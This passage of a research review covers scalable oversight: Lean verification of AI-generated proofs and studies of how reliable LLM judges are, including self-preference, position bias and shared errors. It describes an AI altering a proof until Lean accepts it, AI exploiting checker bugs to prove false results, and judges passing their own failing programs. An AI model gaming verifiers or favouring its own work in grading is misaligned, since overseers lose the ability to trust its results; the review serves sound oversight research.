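This is a clear case of people recognizing an answer that their field had long failed to produce. But they were experts in the subject, so it provides little evidence about overseers who know much less than the model.

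Other AI proofs have been much harder to read. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz, who had worked toward such a proof for years, called the paper impossible to read without AI help. When Aaronson wrote, hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs.

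OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many of the results with a different kind of check, a formal proof in the programming language Lean. A formal proof breaks a long argument down to the basic rules of logic. It is in effect a certificate that a computer can check, because the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, confirms that each step follows.

Until recently, writing formal proofs was too slow for routine use, but the stronger model can now write the certificate. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

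The most prominent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had obtained with Anthropic's models, in 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers checked it within about a day, using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the answers:

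1. **Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?** Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it was the theorem Alpöge had proved.
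4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), the last step, checking the proof, took one proof checker 27 minutes and 42 seconds and another 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A later version has only 76,000 lines. 听雨's *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Waterloo rebuilt it separately and ran six checks, all of which it passed. Both groups used the AI agent Claude Code to help run the process, but relied on the proof checkers to verify the logic.

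Somebody still has to understand what the proof proves, even if nobody involved in such a check understands the proof itself. To show how easily a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this statement as well formed but reject any attempted proof of it. A mistake that made the statement true but weaker than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would then accept the proof.

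In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so. Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the code states the right theorem, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

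The formal proof may also differ from the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem can then be true while the published explanation contains an error, which matters to an overseer who wants to reuse the explanation as well as the result.

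So far, formal checks have a good record. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, since most people who trust Lean haven't followed the proof. But Lean is an unusually good authority, because it would normally reject a proof with a gap in its logic.

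A checker can still accept a wrong proof if it has bugs, and AI agents are very good at finding bugs. Bugs in Lean's kernel have made it possible to prove that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove something false. He saw no sign that this had happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes one defense. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof that the checker is consistent if standard set theory is. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the software that compiles and runs it, so the developers also translated it into another programming language, Rust. The same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions, so if one accepts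 a false proof, the other should reject it. Volunteers ran both on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

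## How judges do on questions they answer wrongly

Few answers come with a proof that a program can check. An overseer checking a set of accounts or a summary of medical research usually has to rely on a judge that may not know the right answer either. Researchers can test how reliable such a judge is by having it answer the questions itself, then comparing how accurate its verdicts are on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

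### Expert marks for 1,200 answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *No Free Labels*, using 200 questions. Financial analysts wrote 160 of them, on business and finance, with full solutions. One question lists the payments on a two-year telephone lease and asks how the lease affects the company's accounts for the first nine months. The other 40 were math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots. Six models answered every question, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

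In one task, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. It saw each pair in both orders, and if it changed its choice, the result counted as a tie. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts beyond chance. In each cell, the first number is for questions the judge had answered correctly and the second is for those it had answered wrongly.

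| Judge, choosing between two answers | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

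When chance agreement is 50%, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. Ignoring ties, this means GPT-4o picked the right answer in about 89% of pairs when it had answered the question correctly, and in about 65% when it had not. Under signal detection theory, 65% corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.5. If a neutral judge with that ability saw one answer at a time, it would accept 61% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones. GPT-4o could recognize some right answers it had failed to produce, but not reliably, while Phi-4 did no better than guessing.

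Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helped when that answer was right but usually made the judge worse when it was wrong. A human-written reference restored most of the lost agreement with the experts, and could make up for a large difference in ability between judges. When marking single answers, the small Qwen model with a human reference agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one (0.63 against 0.47).

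Part of the drop from 0.78 to 0.30 may come from judges preferring their own answers, which were among the candidates. If three of the six models answer a question correctly, there are nine possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and three of them include the judge's own answer. A judge that prefers its own answers will do well on those three pairs when it answered correctly and badly when it didn't.

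The other feature probably makes the drop look too small. Each judge answered each question only once, and the experts marked strictly, so an arithmetic slip made an answer wrong even if the judge could have solved the problem. If the researchers had tested each judge repeatedly and kept only the questions it failed every time, its agreement with the experts might have been lower still.

The judges also marked single answers as correct or incorrect:

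| Judge, marking one answer | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.16 | 0.52 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.65 |

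When given a human reference, three of the five judges agreed with the experts at least as well on questions the judges had answered wrongly as on the others. This suggests that answers to those questions are not especially hard to mark for someone who has the solution.

The figures without a reference are harder to interpret than those for pairs. Other models tend to get the same questions wrong as the judge, so fewer of the candidate answers to those questions are right. That alone can lower kappa, as it did for the lenient judge in the earlier example. Pairs avoid this problem because each contains exactly one right and one wrong answer.

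### How rare right answers can imitate a loss of ability

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model's ability to judge answers is largely independent of its ability to produce them. They had 11 judges mark answers one at a time on 21 tasks and scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of correct answers they accepted with the share of accepted answers that were correct.

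At first their results seemed to show a larger drop than Krumdick and colleagues had found. On MMLU-Pro, the ten-option knowledge test, the judges' F1 was between 0.86 and 0.91 on questions they had answered correctly and between 0.33 and 0.55 on those they had answered wrongly. For Llama 3.1 405B, it fell from 0.89 to 0.33.

A judge can produce almost the same fall without becoming any worse at judging. Suppose it always accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that 70% of the candidate answers are right on questions it can answer, but only 10% on questions it cannot:

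- **Questions it can answer:** Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 665 right ones and 120 wrong ones. Its precision is 665/785, or 0.85, and its F1 is 0.90.
- **Questions it cannot answer:** It accepts 95 right answers and 360 wrong ones. Its precision is 95/455, or 0.21, and its F1 is 0.34.

The example shows that base rates could have caused the whole fall, so we cannot tell from F1 whether the judge's ability changed. Because the two shares of right answers are invented, whether base rates did cause the whole fall remains unknown.

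The fall in F1 depends on the judge being lenient, because a judge that rejects nearly all wrong answers keeps a high F1 even when right answers are rare. The judges Lin and colleagues tested were lenient. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Even some strong judges, such as Llama 3.1 405B, rejected only about 60% of wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

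Lin and colleagues removed part of the effect of base rates with a partial correlation. For each question, let *G* be 1 if the judge answers it correctly, *J* be 1 if the judge's verdict on the candidate answer is correct, and *A* be 1 if the candidate answer is right. Each is otherwise 0. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of these variables, the link between answering and judging that remains after controlling for *A* is:

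*r*(*G*, *J* | *A*) = [*r*(*G*, *J*) − *r*(*G*, *A*) *r*(*J*, *A*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*G*, *A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*, *A*)²)]

The researchers calculated this for all 11 judges on three sets of questions. The result was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5, so they called the link weak.

### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

A correlation below 0.3 can still mean a large difference in accuracy. When both variables can only be 0 or 1, the correlation is:

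*r* = (difference in judging accuracy) × √[*g*(1 − *g*) / (*j*(1 − *j*))]

Here *g* is the share of questions the judge answers correctly and *j* is the share of its verdicts that are correct. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o answered about 70% of the 200 questions correctly. If it judged 89% of pairs correctly on the questions it answered correctly and 65% on the rest, then *j* is about 0.82, and the correlation is 0.24 × √(0.21/0.149), or just under 0.3.

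One team's dramatic drop would therefore count as a weak correlation by the other team's standard. An overseer should care more about the drop than the correlation. If a judge's accuracy falls from 89% to 65% on the questions where the overseer needs help, its ability to judge is not "largely independent" of what it knows.

Neither study shows how much of the difference comes from the judge's inability to answer the questions itself. Questions that a judge answers wrongly are harder on average, and hard questions may also attract more convincing wrong answers, so a judge might do badly on them even if it could answer them. Controlling for whether one candidate answer is right removes some of this effect, because candidate answers to hard questions are wrong more often, but the correctness of one answer is a crude measure of difficulty. Using balanced pairs doesn't remove the effect either,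 because two answers to a hard question can still be harder to tell apart.

Three choices by Lin and colleagues also limit what their results say about weak overseers:

- Their judges were mostly stronger than the three models whose answers they marked, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 in its 8B and 70B versions. Judges catch the errors of weak models more easily, as Zhou and colleagues found with worked solutions.
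- On the math and MMLU-Pro questions, the prompt told judges to solve the problem before marking the answer. This encourages a judge to compare the candidate with its own answer instead of checking the candidate directly.
- Several tasks asked which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. A judge that gets such a question wrong may have different taste rather than a gap in its knowledge.

When Lin and colleagues explicitly gave each judge its own answers as references, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, this improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than about half of the questions and worsened those of the rest. Similarly, when GPT-4o judged pairs, using its own answers helped on questions it had answered correctly and hurt on the others. Using its own answers as references makes a judge's performance easier to predict, but it suppresses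 the judge's ability to recognize a right answer that differs from its own, which weak-to-strong oversight requires.

A better test would compare judges on the same answers. Suppose one judge can answer a question about leases but not one about bonds, and another judge can answer the question about bonds but not the one about leases. Both mark the same answers to both questions. If knowledge matters, the first judge should have the advantage on leases and the second on bonds, whichever question is harder. With many judges and questions, a researcher could fit this model:

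log-odds of a correct verdict = *a*(judge) + *b*(answer) + *k* × *G*

The first term adjusts for some judges being better overall, and the second for some answers being harder to mark. After these adjustments, *k* is the advantage of being able to answer the question. Krumdick and colleagues already have the data for a first version of this analysis, because five judges marked the same answers. It should leave out each judge's own answers.

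An experiment could go further by randomly assigning what each judge knows. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts. Researchers could teach a judge a random half of such facts, then have it mark answers about all of them. For reasoning problems, they could have the judge attempt each one many times and keep those it never solves. To resemble weak-to-strong oversight, the candidate answers should come from a stronger model and include its natural mistakes. The results should include both acceptance rates.

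### Solving and judging the same hard questions

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores as solvers and as judges. They asked GPT-4o hard questions several times and kept 350 that it answered correctly at least once and wrongly at least once. For each question, a judge then had to pick the correct answer from a pair containing one right and one wrong answer. The same model wrote both, so their style gave the judge little help.

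GPT-4o chose correctly in just 56.6% of pairs. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than random guessing, but a judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, because it normally has to choose the right answer with the two answers shown in both orders.

The table shows how often three models solved the questions and how often they chose the right answer as judges.

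| | All questions: solved / judged | Math: solved / judged | Coding: solved / judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% / 57% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% / 64% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 47% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

The overall scores are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. But they compared only a handful of models, and averages don't show whether a model misjudges the questions it fails to solve. The results also vary greatly by subject. The models judged math better than they solved it, perhaps because calculation errors are easy to spot, but they were worse at judging code than at writing it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that writes good code will also review it well.

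A second set of pairs better shows how judges do on questions they find hard. Tan and colleagues built these 270 pairs in the same way, but from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own, which were chosen from questions it had answered inconsistently. GPT-4o, the weaker judge on the first set, scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs.

Two results are more encouraging. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored between 70.6% and 80.9%, depending on how much reasoning it did, so the other judges' low scores are not a fixed limit. Skywork built a small reward model by training Llama 3.1 8B on preferences between answers. It scored 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the original model and 56.6% for GPT-4o. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because a reward model rates each answer separately and the order of the answers cannot affect its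 ratings. But the result suggests that training can make a small model about as good as GPT-4o at judging GPT-4o's answers.

### What a reference answer changes

Without a reference answer, judges tend to be too lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found this in three languages. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human marks generally supported the changes. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar problem with ratings on a scale. The 12 judges tested gave mostly high ratings because most answers look good when seen alone, and their ratings of the same answer varied from one run to the next.

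References help so much partly because a judge can compare an answer with the reference instead of having to recognize a correct answer unaided. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. The paper notes that part of the last gain is mechanical, since a right answer repeats the reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also found that models with a reference could judge answers accurately even when they had answered the question wrongly themselves.

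Giving a judge a wrong reference answer can be worse than giving it none. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or badly argued. One answer was that three points lie on a line, when they form a triangle with an area of 3.

The judges also received references that people had edited to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement with the experts across the five judges was 0.69 with a correct human reference, 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. References to unrelated questions did not lower agreement overall. Correct references by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human ones (0.61), so a person who is able to check a model's solution can save time by doing that instead of writing one.

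Some judges have the opposite problem and ignore the reference when it conflicts with their own answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four question sets with false ones and told 13 judges to mark answers by the reference. In one example, the reference and the candidate answer both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge marked the answer incorrect. The table shows how often judges followed the instructions on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false references were answers to other questions.

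| Judge | With the original references | With false references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 50% |
| Qwen3 30B | 99% | 49% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% |

The judges' main error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference did not conflict with their beliefs. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a judge may have weaker beliefs. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step worsened the problem on SciQ when the references were absurd and slightly reduced it when they were plausible.

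Rejecting an absurd reference breaks the rules of this test, but it is sensible if the goal is to find the truth. It is more worrying when a judge rejects a correct reference because its own answer is wrong. The results with human references, on questions that judges had answered wrongly, show how often this might happen. On pairs, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the experts almost perfectly on such questions (0.92), while Yi 1.5 34B often failed to use the reference properly and agreed with them much less (0.56).

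Newer judges seem more likely to defer to a reference than to overrule it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models mark answers to physics questions. Official solutions brought their marks closer to those of human markers, and false solutions made the marks less accurate, though the judges still ranked the answers in roughly the right order. Deference helps an overseer only if someone has made sure the reference is right.

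References can also mislead a judge when a question has many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that a judge flagged correct sentences as errors more often when it had a reference summary, although under one of the paper's two scoring methods the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

### Tests of newer judges

Most of these judges are old by the standards of late 2026. The five that Krumdick and colleagues tested date from 2024, and the newest ones in the study by Lin and colleagues date from the first half of 2025. Newer models can answer many of the questions that GPT-4o could not, so they should judge answers to those questions better. It is harder to tell whether they also judge better on questions they still cannot answer, because the studies of newer judges do not report results for those questions separately.

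In the physics study, judges working without solutions gave marks that had a rank correlation above 0.6 with those of human markers. This result is of limited help here because the judges were far stronger than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had written the answers.

A November 2026 study comes closer, because a judge probably could not answer its questions unaided. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) uses 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, with correct answers calculated from a database of 45,441 devices. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B answered every question, and 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were right. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B itself and the smaller Qwen3-8B.

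Each judge marked the answers under three conditions, seeing either the calculated answer as a reference, the passages and database results that the system had retrieved, or neither. The last column gives the chance that an accepted answer is right, calculated from the other columns with Bayes' rule.

| Judge and what it saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
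|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reference | 98% | 0.1% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved material | 67% | 9% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, neither | 69% | 11% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B, reference | 83% | 10% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B, retrieved material | 59% | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B, neither | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, reference | 93% | 17% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, retrieved material | 56% | 26% | 36% |
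| Qwen3-8B, neither | 78% | 58% | 26% |

Claude Opus 5.5's kappa was 0.982 with the reference and 0.557 without it. Even without the reference, its approval raised the chance that an answer was right from 20% to 62%, but it was far stronger than the model that wrote the answers. Qwen3-8B, the only judge smaller than that model, is the closest match to a weak overseer, and its approval raised the chance only to 26%.

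The retrieved material raised Claude Opus 5.5's kappa only slightly, to 0.576. Each judge saw at most eight passages, while a median can depend on hundreds of papers. Without a reference, Claude's verdicts were barely better than chance on questions that asked it to compare materials or describe a trend over several years.

Answers to questions about a single paper were also hard to judge. Without a reference, Claude accepted 35% of the wrong answers. A paper may report efficiencies for several devices, and a judge that sees only the answer cannot check whether the number belongs to the right device.

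The best of the six systems, which could query the database, was right 52.6% of the time, and its errors were the hardest to detect. Without a reference, Claude accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the systems that only searched text. When Han and colleagues showed Claude the database queries and their results, it detected some mistakes, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of a median, but still accepted 26% of the wrong answers. With the reference, it accepted 0.8%.

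## Familiar wrong answers and errors that models share

A judge usually gives a verdict even when it doesn't know whether an answer is right, and that verdict may then depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, showing every pair in both orders. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed, and Gemma 2 did so in 78.8%.

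Random error cannot explain why Gemma changed its choice 78.8% of the time when the order of the answers was reversed. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, it changes its choice with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than half. If it instead picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*, it changes its choice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so Gemma's rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88.

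Developers can cancel out the effect of order by showing each pair both ways. Familiarity, which leads people to accept false claims, is harder to remove. The closest counterpart in a language model is how predictable it finds a text. The standard measure is perplexity, calculated from the probability *p*ₜ that the model gave to each of the *T* tokens (words or parts of words) in the text:

Perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ]

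A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as it would be with four equally likely options. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable to the model.

### Why judges favor their own answers

Much of the research on familiarity in judges began with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favor any text they find predictable, which usually includes their own.

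One study tested GPT-4 as a judge on conversations in which people had chosen between its reply and another model's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own reply.

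The difference of 52 percentage points may overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs, so it was usually the better one, and some of the votes against it may have been mistakes that a perfect judge of quality would also have disagreed with.

Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favored predictable replies more strongly than people did, whether or not one of the replies was the judge's own. The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities, which measure how predictable a reply is to the model.

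Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern within model families. No judge rated its own answers, but judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Same-family answers were also more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other answers. Controlling for predictability shrank the family effect in their regression by 61%.

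This doesn't show that predictability caused the preference. Models in one family may have similar standards for a good answer, which would make them both better at predicting each other's answers and more likely to prefer those answers. Awuni and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

### Separating preference from quality

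A judge may favor its own answers because they are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers and found that strong models' self-preference was mostly justified. But when strong models were wrong, they favored their own answers more often than weaker models did.

Even that result may not reflect a preference for their own work. A judge that answered a question wrongly may also have trouble judging other models' answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They had a judge choose between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer and had it choose again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

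Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. But some larger models still clearly preferred their own outputs. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of beating the right one, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

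The results were similar, though less precise, when the replacement gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The remaining preference may therefore come from how an answer is worded or argued. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also explores style and the data used in the later stages of training as possible sources of self-preference.

The 90% means that these judges chose wrong answers mostly because they could not tell them from right ones. Using a judge that had not written any of the answers would not solve that problem, so the figure should not reassure an overseer.

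Some newer models favor their own work much more. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether programs would pass particular tests, and ran the programs to check. The table shows how often six of the judges said that a program passed a test it failed.

| Judge | Its own programs | Programs by other model families |
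|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6% | 8% |

GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97% of the time overall, so this weakness would not have been visible in its average accuracy. Strong models make subtler mistakes, which might explain some of the difference. But on tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program about five times as often as Claude's.

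Predictability does not fully explain the effect either. Among the programs that nine open judges found most predictable, the judges wrongly passed their own about 1.5 times as often as other models'. Whether a judge recognized its own work mattered more. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not.

Another explanation is that a model may misread a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges that program, even if it doesn't recognize the program as its own. Pombal and colleagues found that the effect persisted among programs that were equally hard for the 12 judges on average, but this does not rule out a misreading specific to GPT-5.

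### Repetition, length and tone

Researchers have also tested whether language models show the illusory truth effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) adapted the human experiment and included ratings of qualities other than truth, to check whether repetition raised every rating. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that the effect depends on the model. Repetition did not significantly change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, while another model rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important and less interesting.

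A deployed model normally does not learn from one prompt to the next, so these experiments measure the effect of repetition within a prompt. They provide little evidence about how a false claim repeated on thousands of websites can influence a judge through its training.

Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier findings that an answer's length and tone can bias judges. A researcher could measure the effect of confidence by writing a hesitant and a confident version of the same wrong answer and comparing how often a judge accepts each.

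### Wrong answers that the judge would also have given

Wrong answers are especially dangerous when the judge would have given them too. A judge that would name Sydney as the capital of Australia has no basis for rejecting the same answer from a stronger model. The overseer may then take the two models' agreement as confirmation.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

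P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 9% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 16.6%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA. It compares how often two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice test with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy:

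CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add the products. They then average over all questions. If the models give the right option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *m* options, then:

Chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1)

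If two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 60% on four-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or 0.41. If their observed agreement is 0.65, their CAPA is 0.40. CAPA counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong options, so it is more informative than a count of the questions that both get wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without options or reference answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy (the partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

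Judges would produce this pattern if they accepted mistakes they share with other models, or if they favored answers written in a style similar to their own. The study does not separate the two explanations.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more correlated errors among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

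Part of this trend may come from the questions. A capable model can rule out the implausible options, so when it is wrong it tends to choose the most tempting one, and so do other capable models. CAPA's formula for chance agreement assumes that wrong choices are spread evenly. Whatever explains the trend, an overseer has the same problem, because the judge will accept the tempting answer.

### Does a judge from another family help?

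Predictability can also help detect errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer questions and a second model read the answers without giving a verdict. They treated an answer as suspect if it had high perplexity under the second model, meaning that the second model predicted it poorly. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer to MMLU questions, the wrong answer had the higher perplexity about 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only about 59% of the time.

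On MMLU, checkers that were much more accurate than the first model did no better than those that were only slightly more accurate. Some of the best results came from models of the same size but different families. Stronger checkers did help on TriviaQA, where a model has to know the fact and cannot choose from a list. They ranked pairs correctly 78% of the time when they were much more accurate than the first model, and 59% when they were only slightly more accurate. Qwen-7B did worse than chance, at 42%, when it checked the almost equally accurate Mistral-7B.

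Models of the same size are not always equally capable. In one of the best MMLU pairs, Qwen-7B, which scored 72% on the test, checked answers from OLMo-7B, which scored 56%. Gorbett and Jana did not test any checker less accurate than the model it checked, so their results don't directly apply to weak-to-strong oversight.

In the same study, asking the second model whether an answer was correct worked much less well than measuring its perplexity, or how improbable the answer was to the model. On MMLU, the model's stated confidence ranked pairs correctly 52% of the time, compared with 75% for perplexity on the same set of model pairs. Gekhman and colleagues had found the opposite when models judged their own answers. Perplexity can therefore reflect knowledge that a judge's verdict misses, but it will mislead whenever the wrong answer is more familiar.

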